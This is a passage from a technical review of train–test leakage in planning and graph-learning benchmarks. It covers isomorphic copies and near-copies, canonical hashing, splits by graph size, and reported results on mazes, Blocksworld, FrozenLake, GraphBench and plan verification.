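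Neural networks can also supply a hash. In *Learning Efficiency Meets Symmetry Breaking*, Bai, Thiébaux and Trevizan (2025) rounded a graph network's internal output and hashed it to skip symmetric states during search. This raised the number of problems solved across 16 domains from 803 to 1,048. Occasional collisions are acceptable in a planner, where speed matters. An exact tool is better for a split, since small numerical differences before rounding could give two isomorphic copies different hashes.

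### A clean split and a spectral shortcut

Cohen and colleagues avoided the problem by generating their 12 million graphs with an existing enumeration method that produces each connected graph of 3 to 10 nodes once, up to renaming of the nodes. They put 80% of the graphs into training and 20% into testing, so all queries on a graph stayed on the same side. From these they drew about one million training instances and 500,000 test instances, spread as evenly as possible over graph sizes and path lengths. For each pair of nodes, they used the path in one direction only.

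They also renamed the nodes at random and shuffled the edge list each time they used an instance in training or testing. Two-layer transformers learned the task, while one-layer models failed. A lookup table of training puzzles could not explain the 99.42% test accuracy, even if it treated renamed copies as the same puzzle. The evidence is weaker for the smallest graphs, because only 141 classes have six nodes or fewer, and 20% of those is about 28.

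Cohen and colleagues then looked for the method inside the network. In its second layer, some attention heads (the components that gather information from other tokens) focus on the edges at the current node, and others focus on the edges at the goal. The first layer seems to give each edge a position, placing edges close together if they are close in the graph. In a model with four heads per layer, the distances between these positions correlated at 0.92 with distances calculated by a standard mathematical method.

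That method starts from the line graph, which has one node for every edge of the original graph and links two nodes if their original edges share an end. The normalised Laplacian of the line graph is a matrix with 1s on its diagonal and −1/√(*d<sub>i</sub>d<sub>j</sub>*) wherever nodes *i* and *j* are linked; *d<sub>i</sub>* is the number of links at node *i*. The eigenvectors with the smallest non-zero eigenvalues give each original edge its coordinates.

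This is the basis of Spectral Line Navigation, the approximate rule mentioned earlier. At each step, the rule compares every edge at the current node with every edge at the goal, finds the closest pair, and moves along the current node's edge in that pair. It repeats this until it reaches the goal.

The six-node example from the introduction needs only one coordinate. Scaled so that A–C is at 1, the edges have these positions:

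| Edge | A–C | A–B | B–E | B–D | D–E | D–F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.02 | −0.28 | −0.65 | −0.68 |

To go from A to F, the algorithm looks for edges close to D–F, the only edge at the goal. From A, it picks A–B over A–C by a small margin. It then picks B–D and D–F, which gives the correct path A, B, D, F.

The algorithm scored 99.32%, almost as well as the model, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that the model uses the algorithm. One coordinate was enough for about 80% of graphs. Cohen and colleagues used more for the others, and they report the number needed to find the shortest path. If they chose that number by checking the answers, the algorithm would score lower with a fixed number of coordinates. The number of internal dimensions a model needs is more convincing evidence. The algorithm should need at least as many as the graph has edges, and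 a ten-node graph can have 45. Models with 64 or more dimensions learned the task. A model with 32 failed, and it also failed when the graphs had up to 35 edges, but it succeeded when they had at most 25. Narrow models might also struggle for other reasons, but a limit close to the predicted one supports the idea that the model uses the algorithm.

### When coping with new names is a real test

One objection is that solving a renamed puzzle is itself generalization. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* argues that a model has to learn a general method to solve path-star graphs because the node names and edge order change every time, even though the shape stays the same.

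Its results support the objection. The models reached 100% accuracy on as many as 200,000 training graphs, but on new graphs of the same shape they did no better than picking an arm at random, even though every test instance had a renamed copy in training. To use a stored answer, a model would have to match the new names to the old ones. On a star, this means tracing the goal's arm back to the centre, which already solves the puzzle.

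Random names were not the main cause of the failure, though. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, trained small transformers on two million examples for each number of arms from two to five. With shuffled edges, none of the 11 runs in any of these settings learned the task. When he kept each arm's edges in order and put the query before the graph, every run learned it, even though the names were still random. The training objective also matters. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), a model that also learned to predict the order of later tokens scored 100% on a star with five arms. This shows that the model can trace an arm under new names, but not that it can handle branches, loops or other arm lengths.

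Other evidence also suggests that models do not automatically recognise a structure after its parts are renamed. *Detecting Differences Is Not Understanding Structure* (2026) gave language models 400 random graphs, each paired with a renamed copy, and asked whether the two were isomorphic. Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta wrongly answered "no" for most pairs in every condition. This is only indirect evidence about planning, because recognising a copy is a different task from solving it.

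Whether the objection holds depends on the training data and on the claim. If a model has trained on each puzzle under only a few sets of node names, success on renamed copies shows that it has learned to ignore names, but not that it can solve a new graph structure. If the designer renames the nodes on every pass through the training data, as Cohen and colleagues did for up to 2,000 passes, another renaming adds little, and the test mostly measures memory of the training puzzles. A designer who cares about both abilities can use two test sets, one of renamed training puzzles and one of puzzles from unseen isomorphism classes.

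New names are a much harder test if the old ones carried meaning. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, replaced every action, relation and object name in 360 planning tasks with random strings:

| Model | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
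| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

The best of these models, since overtaken by newer ones, lost only 6% of its solutions. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight domains from their structure alone, so memory of similar tasks may have helped. But recognition does not explain why it lost so few, because it lost seven solutions in those four domains and seven in the other four.

### Mazes written in coordinates

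Arbitrary renaming is the wrong comparison for a maze whose cells have names like (2,3), because the name gives the cell's position and determines which cells could be next to it. Renaming the cells at random would link opposite corners of the grid, and the result would no longer be a maze. A straight corridor and a bent one may be isomorphic as graphs, but a model that uses coordinates has to give answers that differ by more than a change of names.

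The relevant copies come from transformations that keep neighbouring cells next to each other. A square grid has eight of these: four rotations, each with or without a reflection. A non-square rectangular grid has four. To find a canonical form, the program can transform the maze, start and goal in each of these ways, write each version as a sorted list and keep the one that comes first alphabetically. If smaller mazes can appear at different places in a larger grid, the program should shift each version to the same corner before writing the list.

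Even eight versions of each maze can produce a large leak on a small grid. A 4 × 4 grid has 100,352 loop-free mazes. If each is equally likely and the training set has 100,000 draws, a test maze with no symmetry has a 99.9% chance of having a rotated or reflected version in training, ignoring the start and goal. On a 5 × 5 grid, with about 558 million mazes and a million training draws, the chance is only about 1%.

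A designer who wants to test graph search without geometry can give the cells random names in both training and testing and use the ordinary canonical form. Changing the names only at test time does not test the same ability. PlanGPT, for instance, was trained only with coordinate names for Visitall's locations, so its collapse under random names does not show how well it could have learned to plan without coordinates.

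## Near-copies and how much they inflate scores

Comparing canonical forms identifies renamed copies of a puzzle, but it misses copies in which a single edge has changed. For example, removing the edge D–E from the six-node graph in the introduction puts it in another isomorphism class, so a split by class could place the original in the training set and the altered version in the test set. Both graphs have the same shortest path from A to F, which is A, B, D, F. The altered version is a near-copy, a test instance that differs from a training instance only in ways that barely affect the solution.

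Near-copies in planning tasks usually come from one of these changes:

- **An edge changes away from the route.** In a maze, this could be a wall that moves in a far corner.
- **The graph gains a dead end**, such as a new node attached to C. An extra ball that is already in the goal room has much the same effect in Gripper.
- **The graph changes everywhere except around the start and goal.** If the route is short, all of it may lie in the part that stays the same.

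A small change does not always produce a near-copy. There are 15 ways to add or remove one edge in the six-node graph. Eight of them leave A, B, D, F as a shortest path, but the other seven make it wrong. For example, adding C–F changes the answer to A, C, F. Variants that change the answer are useful test instances because a model that copies the old answer will fail them.

### The mixture formula

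Let λ be the share of test instances that have a copy or near-copy in training. Then

observed accuracy = λ × accuracy on leaked instances + (1 − λ) × accuracy on clean instances.

Suppose λ, the fraction of test instances that are leaked, is 0.4, and a model solves 100% of the leaked instances and 60% of the clean ones. Its observed accuracy is 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 60% = 76%, which is 16 points higher than its accuracy on clean instances.

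Ivanov, Sviridov and Burnaev (2019), in *Understanding Isomorphism Bias in Graph Data Sets*, use this formula for exact copies. They prove that the overall score exceeds the clean score only if the model does better on leaked instances than on clean ones. A large λ is therefore a warning, but does not by itself show that a score is inflated.

The formula also gives a worst case for a published score. Accuracy on leaked instances can't exceed 100%, so clean accuracy is at least (observed − λ)/(1 − λ). A model that scores 99% with λ = 0.4 must solve at least 98% of the clean instances. With λ = 0.95, that minimum falls to 80%, and with λ = 0.99 it falls to zero. So near-copies can explain a near-perfect score only if almost every test instance has one.

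The value of λ depends heavily on what counts as a near-copy. For PlanGPT's Visitall data, it is 31% if only exact duplicates count. Counting every problem that shares an initial state with a training problem would be too loose, because problems with the same initial state can have different goals and need different plans. That definition would put λ close to 100%, since Fritzsche and colleagues also found that 2,418 of the 2,419 distinct initial states in the test set occur in the training set.

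Small instances tend to have the most near-copies and are also the easiest to solve, so a model may do better on the leaked group than on the rest even if it copies nothing. It is better to train two models, one with the near-copies and one without, and compare them on the same test instances.

### Measured effects in graph learning

The best measurements come from graph learning, where networks take a graph directly as input, and not from language models that write plans. Most graph networks give the same output whatever the nodes are called, so a renamed copy helps them as much as an exact one, which is not generally true of a language model.

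Ivanov and colleagues used nauty to look for copies in 54 collections of graphs used to test classifiers. In more than 80% of the collections, at least a tenth of the graphs had a copy, and in some collections only 20% of the graphs were unique. Collections of small graphs were among the worst. Letter-low has 2,250 graphs with fewer than five nodes on average, and all but five of them have a copy. Fewer graphs have a copy if node labels must match too. In MUTAG, a collection of molecules, this requirement reduces the share from 42% to 19%.

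Some methods benefited from the copies more than others. On a collection of proteins, a classifier based on Weisfeiler–Leman colours scored 74.7% overall and 95.0% on test graphs with a copy in training. A graph neural network scored 73.7% overall and 83.4% on those graphs. Ivanov and colleagues also built a "peering" version of each method, which looks up the label of the training copy if one exists. They concluded that copies can inflate accuracy by as much as 5 percentage points. Looking up labels did not always help, because some copies had conflicting labels. Conflicting labels can't arise in planning, where isomorphic instances always have the same solutions up to renaming.

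*Rethinking graph classification problem in presence of isomorphism* (2024), a later paper by the same authors, reports that removing isomorphic graphs from the test set can also change the ranking of methods substantially.

Wichitwechkarn, Day and colleagues (2020), in *The Role of Isomorphism Classes in Multi-Relational Datasets*, studied neural networks that infer from the motion of five particles which of them interact through springs or electric charges. When the test set excluded every interaction graph with an isomorphic copy in training, accuracy fell from 60.9% to 52.5% for one model and from 60.4% to 50.7% for another. Leakage may not explain the whole drop. The generator produced some isomorphism classes over a hundred times as often as others, so the classes missing from training were mostly rare ones, which may be harder. The standard deviation between runs was also as high as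 6 points.

A second experiment in the same paper varied the graphs and the particles' starting conditions separately. With two types of interaction, the model scored 96.5% on new graphs with familiar starting conditions and 94.3% on familiar graphs with new starting conditions, but only 53.4% when both were new. A planning test that changes only the graph or only the query could inflate scores in the same way. The drop did not occur with three types of interaction, where the corresponding scores were 60.4%, 54.8% and 56.7%.

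### Copies in edit-distance benchmarks

The largest effects come from networks that estimate edit distance, the smallest number of changes to nodes and edges that turns one graph into a renamed copy of another. Roy, Meher and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Graph Matching Systems Deserve Better Benchmarks*, found that the popular LINUX collection has 1,000 graphs but only 89 distinct ones. In the standard split, 91.3% of the pairs of test graphs matched pairs from training. They removed the copies, split the remaining graphs and trained 11 methods again. The table gives the mean squared error for five of them on LINUX and on a version of the AIDS collection with node labels, where only 0.24% of test pairs had leaked:

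| Method | LINUX, with copies | LINUX, without | AIDS, with copies | AIDS, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERIC | 0.049 | 1.013 | 1.255 | 1.369 |
| GMN-Match | 0.062 | 0.823 | 0.811 | 0.825 |
| EGSC | 0.071 | 3.297 | 0.993 | 1.135 |
| GraphSim | 0.165 | 2.511 | 1.494 | 1.345 |
| ISONET | 0.323 | 5.146 | 0.995 | 1.032 |

Errors on LINUX rose at least 13-fold for all five methods but changed little on AIDS, as would be expected if copies caused the low errors on LINUX. Part of the rise may come from the smaller data set, since the clean split leaves only about 53 training graphs, down from 600. But those 600 contained at most 89 distinct graphs, so the loss of variety was much smaller than the loss of data.

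On LINUX, EGSC had the fourth-lowest error of the 11 methods with copies included, but only the ninth-lowest without them. Roy and colleagues saw no major ranking reversals, which seems to understate this change.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Generalization of Neural Graph Edit Distance Models*, built a larger benchmark with 5,523 graphs from 11 collections. They removed isomorphic copies and split the graphs before forming pairs, so no test graph could appear in a training pair. They also reported results for pairs of two test graphs separately from results for pairs with only one. On this split, 18 of 20 neural methods still had lower errors than the best conventional approximation, so leakage does not explain all of their success. None of the 20 had lower errors than that approximation on a collection it had not trained on. Near-copies within each collection may have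 contributed to this weaker performance on new collections, but the collections also differ in graph size, labels and structure.

### Language models trained to plan

No published study appears to have measured how much near-copies raise the score of a language model trained to plan. Fritzsche and colleagues come closest, but they counted overlaps in only one domain and did not compare accuracy on leaked and clean problems.

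Near-copies are probably common in work on synthetic planning tasks. *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (2021), a study of image networks trained to solve mazes, reports that no maze appeared in both the training and test sets. This rules out exact copies, but not mazes that differ by one moved wall. In *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026), all the 10 × 10 maze problems share one wall layout and differ only in their start and goal.

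Near-copies are hard to avoid when Blocksworld problems are small. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) fine-tuned a nine-billion-parameter language model on problems with three to five blocks, and the model solved nearly all of 166 held-out problems. If each goal specifies the position of every block, there are only 2,368 problems of these sizes, up to renaming the blocks: 29 with three blocks, 228 with four and 2,111 with five. Unless the training set is very small, many held-out problems will be one move away from a training problem.

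The best evidence that near-copies matter for transformers comes from an experiment on arithmetic. *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024) treats each problem with inputs *a* and *b* as a point on a grid. It removes a square of points from training and tests the model on them, so most test problems have no close neighbours in the training set. The models reached 100% accuracy on a random split, but their accuracy dropped in "holes" inside the square. *Reasoning is Periodicity?* (2025), which reused the method, held out 441 of about 10,000 problems and made sure that every token still appeared in training. The holes therefore suggest that the models needed similar examples, and not just familiar numbers. It is unclear how far this carries over to graphs with random node names, where a model has to match the names before it can use the answer from a similar graph.

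### Edit distance to the nearest training instance

The most direct way to find near-copies is to compute the edit distance from each test instance to its nearest training instance, matching start to start and goal to goal. This is slow. Liu and colleagues gave an exact solver 300 seconds per pair and kept only the pairs it finished. Comparing 10,000 test instances with a million training instances would involve ten billion pairs.

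For small distances, a much faster method is to make every one-edge variant of a test instance, compute each variant's canonical form and look it up in a table of training hashes. A 20-node graph has 190 such variants, so 10,000 test instances need 1.9 million canonical forms. To catch extra dead ends, the program also deletes each node that has only one edge, and attaches a new node to each of the 20 existing ones in turn. Checking two-edge changes adds 17,955 variants per instance, which is slower but still possible for small graphs.

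Some existing tools already remove some copies and near-copies. *GEDAN* (2025) excludes any graph at distance zero from another graph, which catches only exact copies. The maze-dataset library from *A Configurable Library for Generating and Manipulating Maze Datasets* (2023) has a filter that removes similar mazes by Hamming distance, the number of positions where two mazes differ. A designer should run this filter on the whole pool before the split. Because it compares mazes position by position, it will usually miss rotated copies.

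A distance is useful for this purpose only if instances that are close together tend to have similar solutions. *Improving Large Language Model Planning with Action Sequence Similarity* (2025) computes the correlation between task similarity and plan similarity for several ways of representing a task. The same check can help a designer choose between distances.

### A baseline that copies the nearest answer

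A nearest-neighbour baseline finds the closest training instance to each test instance and copies its solution. An edit-distance solver also matches the nodes of the two graphs, and the baseline uses this matching to rename the nodes in the stored path. The copied path is then scored the same way as a model's answer. For the one-edge variants of the six-node example, a baseline that stores the original graph gets 8 out of 15 right (53%).

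If this baseline scores 70% and the model scores 75%, the test is weak evidence that the model plans, though it may. If the baseline scores 5% and the model scores 95%, copying from the nearest instance can't plausibly explain the model's score, but the model could still be using a heuristic or combining parts of several training routes.

Plotting accuracy against distance to the nearest training instance can help distinguish a model that depends on close neighbours from one that uses a correct algorithm, since only the first should do worse as distance grows. The comparison has to hold graph size, path length and lookahead constant, because distant instances are often also harder.

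The arithmetic experiment suggests a stronger version, in which a designer chooses a few hundred test instances, removes every training instance within a certain distance of them, and trains a new model. The designer also trains a control model after removing the same number of training instances, with similar sizes and path lengths, from elsewhere in the original set. Both models are tested on the same chosen instances, so if the first does worse, the removed neighbours are probably the reason.

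### Hashing the part that affects the answer

Another way to catch near-copies is to delete everything irrelevant to the query and hash what remains. One rule is to keep only the nodes and edges that lie on a path from start to goal that visits no node twice. In the six-node example, this removes C and keeps the rest. Adding more dead ends anywhere in the graph doesn't change the hash, so all these versions go to the same side of the split.

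This fails in a maze without loops, where only one such route exists. The relevant part is then a plain chain, so all instances with the same path length have the same hash. A split by hash would put every seven-step maze on the same side, which makes it a crude split by path length. It would also ignore the dead ends, which make such a maze hard.

A looser rule keeps every node *v* for which

d(start, *v*) + d(*v*, goal) ≤ *L* + *k*,

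where d is the shortest-path distance, *L* is the path length and *k* is a margin that the designer chooses. In a loop-free maze, a cell *h* steps off the route has a sum of *L* + 2*h*, so *k* = 4 keeps the first two steps of every side passage. Two mazes then count as copies only if they have the same junctions near the route. In the six-node example, *k* = 0 keeps A, B, D and F, *k* = 1 adds E, and *k* = 2 adds C.

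For mazes written in coordinates, the bends in the route also matter. On a large enough grid, a ten-step route can take any of 5,513 shapes, even when rotations and reflections count as the same. Hashing the shape of the route therefore distinguishes many more instances than hashing the chain.

### How strict to be

A strict filter removes more near-copies, but it also changes what the test measures. Small and common instances have the most neighbours, so the filter removes them first, and the remaining instances are larger, rarer and often harder. A lower score could come from the removal of near-copies or from this change in the mix of instances.

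Keeping near-copies on the same side of a split can leave few independent examples. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) trained graph networks to find which connections inside a small transformer carry out its task. They used five checks, such as matching source programs and isomorphic circuits, to group related cases, including those linked only through other cases. They then kept each group on one side of the split. They excluded 51 of the 92 candidate cases, including 48 duplicates. The 25 cases left for training and validation formed only seven groups. The largest test graph had 1,520 edges, compared with 262 for the largest in the training pool, so their test also measures generalization to larger graphs.

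Chaining matches in this way fails if a one-edge difference counts as a match and the pool is dense. Adding or removing one edge at a time can turn any connected graph into any other with the same number of nodes. In a pool like Cohen and colleagues', which contains every connected graph of up to ten nodes, all the ten-node graphs would form a single group.

Removing near-copies from the training set instead keeps the test distribution intact, but the test set has to be small. A ten-node graph has 45 variants that differ from it by one edge. If the test set is a random 20% of all ten-node graphs, only about 0.004% of the training graphs have no variant in it, so almost nothing would be left to train on. With 0.1% in the test set, which is still more than 11,000 graphs, about 96% of the training graphs remain.

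For most experiments, it is enough to keep exact copies on one side of the split, leave near-copies in the test set, and record each test instance's distance to the training set. The paper can then report λ and accuracy at several distance thresholds, so that readers who prefer a stricter definition of a near-copy can apply their own.

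## Holding out larger instances

A 20-node graph cannot be isomorphic to a 10-node graph, so splitting by size keeps renamed copies of training graphs out of the test set without computing canonical forms. The test set can still contain near-copies, such as a training graph with dead ends attached. Success on much larger instances, such as the 99 × 99 mazes that some networks trained on small mazes can solve, is strong evidence that a network isn't looking up stored answers. It is weaker evidence that the network isn't using a heuristic, which may work equally well at every size. Failure is harder to interpret because a larger graph differs from a smaller one in at least six ways, some of which have little to do with planning.

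### What else changes with size

Node names cause the simplest failure. If training graphs use the names 1 to 10 and test graphs use 1 to 20, the model never learns to read the names 11 to 20, and training steadily lowers the probability of writing them because they are never the right answer. The control is to draw the names of every training graph at random from all 20. *Names Don't Matter* (2026) states that swapping interchangeable names in the model's input should then change its output only by the same swap.

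This control works only if the designer knows the largest test size before training. *Interchangeable Token Embeddings for Extendable Vocabulary and Alpha-Equivalence* (Işık, Cinbis and Aydin Gol, 2024) describes an alternative that lets new names be added after training. Each name's embedding combines a part shared by all names with a random part that distinguishes it from the others. On logic and copying tasks, this method generalized to unseen names better than training with random renaming.

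Position codes raise a similar problem, because many transformers learn a separate vector for each position in the sequence, and the vectors for positions beyond the longest training sequence are never trained. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a remedy called the offset trick. If training sequences have 100 tokens and test sequences have 200, the program shifts each training sequence by a random 0 to 100 positions, which trains all 200 vectors. Fritzsche and colleagues left out position codes, and their models solved many harder problems that PlanGPT could not. They also changed how the model handles object names, so removing position codes may explain only part of the gain.

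A longer prompt can also spread attention more thinly. A token's share of a head's attention is e<sup>*s*</sup> divided by the sum of e<sup>*s*</sup> over all tokens, where *s* is the head's score for each token. If the one relevant token scores 4 and the others score 0, it gets 54% of the attention in a 48-token prompt but 37% in a 93-token prompt. A designer can measure the effect of length by testing on small graphs padded to the longer length, or reduce it by padding some of the training prompts.

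Designers often change the average degree by accident when they make graphs larger. An Erdős–Rényi graph with *n* nodes and edge probability *p* has an average degree of *p*(*n* − 1), so the average degree rises with *n* if *p* stays the same. Setting *p* = *d*/(*n* − 1) keeps it at *d*. Shortest paths usually get longer as a graph grows, although they can get shorter if the average degree also rises. The designer can keep path lengths comparable by sampling them from the same distribution at every graph size.

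Finally, a larger graph has more distractors, which are nodes and edges off the route. Ignoring them is part of planning, so the designer should measure their effect separately rather than try to remove it.

### From 10 to 20 nodes with four-edge paths

Suppose the training graphs have 10 nodes and 15 edges, the test graphs have 20 nodes, and every query has a path length of 4. In the format of the six-node example, each edge takes three tokens, the query takes three and the answer takes five.

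| What changes | From 10 to 20 nodes | Control | What is left to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node names | 10 names to 20 | Draw training names from all 20 | Using more than ten names at once |
| Positions | 53 to 98 | Shift each training sequence by 0 to 45 | Linking tokens more than 52 positions apart |
| Prompt length | 48 tokens to 93 | List every edge twice in some training prompts | Handling more than 15 different edges |
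| Average degree | 3 to 6.3, if *p* stays at 1/3 | Give the test graphs 30 edges, which keeps it at 3 | Differences in the highest degrees |
| Path length | Usually longer | Use only queries with path length 4 | Finding an equally long route in a larger graph |
| Distractors | 5 nodes off the route to 15 | Match lookahead, and add the two-graph test below | Searching among more connected alternatives |

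The first control matters most. If the model had trained only on the names 1 to 10, about 98% of the test routes would contain at least one name it had not seen in training, and the test would provide almost no evidence about search.

Even with all six controls, a 20-node graph has both more edges to read and a larger area to search than a 10-node graph. A further test set can separate these two differences by listing two unconnected 10-node graphs in each prompt, with their edges shuffled together and the start and goal in the same graph. These prompts have as many nodes, edges and tokens as those for the connected 20-node graphs, but a search from the start never reaches the other graph.

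If a model scores 98% on new 10-node graphs, 96% on the pairs of unconnected graphs and 60% on connected 20-node graphs, its main problem is the larger search. If it instead scores 62% on the unconnected pairs, irrelevant edges are enough to lower its accuracy, and the 60% on connected graphs is weak evidence about how it searches.

Training a second model directly on 20-node graphs shows whether the network can learn graphs of that size at all. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* found that larger graphs were harder to learn even when the training data included them.

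### GraphBench: from 16 nodes to 512

*GraphBench* (Stoll, Qian and colleagues, 2025) offers a large ready-made size split. For each of seven graph problems, the training set has a million 16-node graphs and the test set has 10,000 128-node graphs. Further tests use graphs of up to 512 nodes. Finding a shortest path is not one of the seven problems. The models are graph networks and graph transformers, so node names and prompt length matter much less than they do for a language model.

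The table shows results at medium difficulty for a graph transformer and GIN, a network in which each node repeatedly combines information from its neighbours. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false answers.

| Problem | Measure | Transformer, 128 nodes | Transformer, 512 nodes | GIN, 128 nodes | GIN, 512 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum spanning tree | F1 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
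| Bridges | F1 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Steiner tree | F1 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Largest clique | F1 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Matching | F1 | 0.70 | 0.58 (384 nodes) | 0.63 | 0.64 (384 nodes) |
| Topological sorting | Error | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

Some scores rise with size, which suggests that something else has changed too. Stoll, Qian and colleagues point out that average degree and connectivity also change, because they kept the generator settings fixed. Their Erdős–Rényi graphs for the bridges problem use *p* = 0.11, which gives an average degree of about 1.7 at 16 nodes (before the generator joins separate pieces), 14 at 128 nodes and 56 at 512.

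A bridge is an edge whose removal cuts a graph in two. Erdős–Rényi graphs with 128 nodes and an average degree of 14 have practically no bridges. The Barabási–Albert graphs in the same test set are trees at the chosen setting, so every edge is a bridge. A model could do well on both families using only the graph's density.

The graph family changes along with size. At the medium level, all training graphs are Erdős–Rényi, while the test graphs come equally from six generators. Even the easy level adds three generators that are absent from training. Isolating the effect of size would require 128-node graphs from the training generator with the degree held steady, and 16-node graphs from the new generators for comparison. The validation graphs also have 128 nodes, so tuning a model on them favors settings that suit the larger size.

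An earlier study, *Generalizable Insights for Graph Transformers in Theory and Practice* (Stoll, Müller and Morris, 2025), also trained models on 16-node graphs. On minimum spanning trees, the models still had an F1 of around 0.85 at 256 nodes. On bridges, F1 ranged from 0.55 to 0.99 depending on what structural information the network received, and was highest when the network received the probabilities that a random walk from one node reaches another. A network can therefore fail on larger graphs because of how it encodes its input, even if it could learn the task with a different encoding.

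### Map size, distance and solution length in FrozenLake

In the grid game FrozenLake, a player has to reach a treasure without stepping into a lake. *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* (Neuhaus, Tanchotikul et al., 2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, a model with seven billion parameters, on 1,000 maps from 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 cells and tested it on maps from 7 × 7 to 10 × 10. Any safe route to the treasure counted as correct.

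Distance is the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps between start and goal. The training maps are all too small for a distance of 6 or more. In a separate experiment, new models were trained on the small training maps placed at random inside 10 × 10 maps, so that distance could change while size stayed the same.

The models received each map as an image, a text description, a character grid or a list of coordinates. Some wrote out their reasoning before answering. The "A\*" version wrote out each step of A\*, a standard search algorithm.

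| Input | Written reasoning | Small maps | Larger maps, any distance | Larger maps, distance 6+ | 10 × 10 only, distance 2–5 | 10 × 10 only, distance 6–9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | None | 74% | 31% | 1% | 35% | 1% |
| Image | Description | 80% | 29% | 3% | 33% | 0% |
| Description | None | 83% | 52% | 8% | 62% | 1% |
| Description | Grid and description | 88% | 47% | 23% | 66% | 23% |
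| Grid | None | 82% | 38% | 1% | 58% | 0% |
| Grid | Grid and description | 91% | 59% | 41% | 76% | 29% |
| Coordinates | None | 87% | 60% | 7% | 71% | 0% |
| Coordinates | Coordinates and description | 95% | 92% | 83% | 88% | 55% |
| Coordinates | A\* | 98% | 89% | 74% | 95% | 62% |

The scores on larger maps with any start–goal distance are inflated, because the start and goal are often close together. If both are placed at random on a 10 × 10 map, the distance is 5 or less about 64% of the time. With coordinates and no written reasoning, the model scored 47% on 10 × 10 maps at any distance but 1% at distances of 6 or more. It must therefore have scored about 73% at the familiar distances of 5 or less, close to its 72% on 6 × 6 maps. Map size alone seems to have reduced its accuracy very little.

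The same calculation for image input gives 19%, compared with 52% on 6 × 6 maps. Larger maps do seem to reduce that model's performance, perhaps because they are harder to read from a picture.

In the fixed-size experiment, accuracy with coordinates and no written reasoning fell sharply, from 43% at distance 5 to 1% at distance 6. With coordinates and descriptions written at each step, accuracy was 74% at distance 5 and 75% at distance 6, and it fell to 44% only at distance 8. When Neuhaus and colleagues trained the model on every shortest solution to each of the same 1,000 maps, instead of just one, average accuracy at distances 6 to 9 rose from 55% to 85%.

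The test maps were also sorted by solution length, measured as the number of moves in the shortest solution. With coordinates as input, models that wrote no reasoning or only a description solved almost no maps that needed more than nine moves, a range with few training examples. Models that wrote coordinates or A\* steps still solved some maps that needed 15 moves. This comparison is harder to interpret than the one for distance because the longest solutions come mostly from the larger maps.

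The models could succeed on larger maps without having learned a correct search. On maps whose shortest routes need at least eight turns, the A\* model scored 10% even at the training sizes. Fine-tuning it on 1,000 more maps, whose shortest routes use all four directions, raised its accuracy on larger maps of this kind from 17% to 55%. The original training maps contained very few such routes, so a random split or a size split would hardly have tested them.

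It is also unclear which sizes are new to a pretrained model. Before fine-tuning, a two-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model solved 78% of the larger maps with distances of 6 or more. After fine-tuning on small maps with coordinates and descriptions, it solved 50%. The model could therefore already solve many of the large maps held out from fine-tuning, and the fine-tuning may have damaged that ability.

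### Fixed and growing sets of objects

In a PDDL domain, size usually means the number of objects. A longer plan may reuse the same objects or involve more objects than any training instance contained. Sarrof and colleagues call these the fixed-universe and variable-universe settings. They study plan verification, in which the model decides whether a plan is valid, given an initial state and a goal.

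The theory uses C-RASP, a small programming language for describing what transformers can compute. A C-RASP program can count the earlier tokens that meet a condition, and add, subtract and compare such counts. The version used here can also look a fixed number of tokens back. According to an earlier theorem, if such a program solves a task, an idealised transformer trained on short inputs will also solve longer ones. In practice, transformers tend to fail on longer inputs when no such program exists.

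C-RASP assumes a fixed vocabulary, so it cannot handle new objects. Sarrof and colleagues extend it to C\*-RASP by adding one operation, which checks whether tokens in two places name the same object (or objects whose numbers differ by a fixed amount). A program can then match the ball in a "pick" action to the ball in an earlier fact, whichever ball it is. They guarantee that, above some unknown threshold, training on inputs up to half the test length is enough.

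Whether counting is enough depends on the domain. In their Colors domain, actions add a colour to a bag or remove it. Take a bag that starts without red and two plans:

- Add red, add red, remove red. The bag ends without red.
- Add red, remove red, add red. The bag ends with red.

Both plans have two additions and one removal, so the model cannot tell them apart by counting. It has to find the last action that affected red, which no C-RASP or C\*-RASP program can do for plans of every length. Such plans are possible in STRIPS, the standard planning formalism, if the domain allows actions that change nothing.

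A domain is well-formed if every effect of an action changes the state. In such a domain, the first plan is illegal because red is already in the bag when the plan adds it a second time. Additions and removals must alternate, so red is in the bag exactly when its starting value (0 or 1) plus the number of additions minus the number of removals equals 1. Delete-free domains, where actions never make a fact false, are even simpler, because a fact is true if it was true at the start or if at least one action has added it.

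The theory predicts that transformers can learn to verify longer plans with more objects in both well-formed and delete-free domains. It proves that some unrestricted STRIPS domains lack this guarantee, but not that all do. Sarrof and colleagues judged 70% of the domains from a 2023 planning competition track to be well-formed.

### What the verification experiments found

They trained eight-layer transformers from scratch on plans of 11 to 100 actions and tested them on plans of 101 to 200. They drew object names from the full list during training, which removes untrained names as an explanation. Half the plans were invalid, so guessing scores 50%. Further tests varied the number of objects and the plan length separately:

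| Domain | Objects | Actions | Well-formed | Other version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colors | 13 | 100 | 99.98% | 80.2% (unrestricted) |
| Colors | 15 | 100 | 99.5% | 66.6% (unrestricted) |
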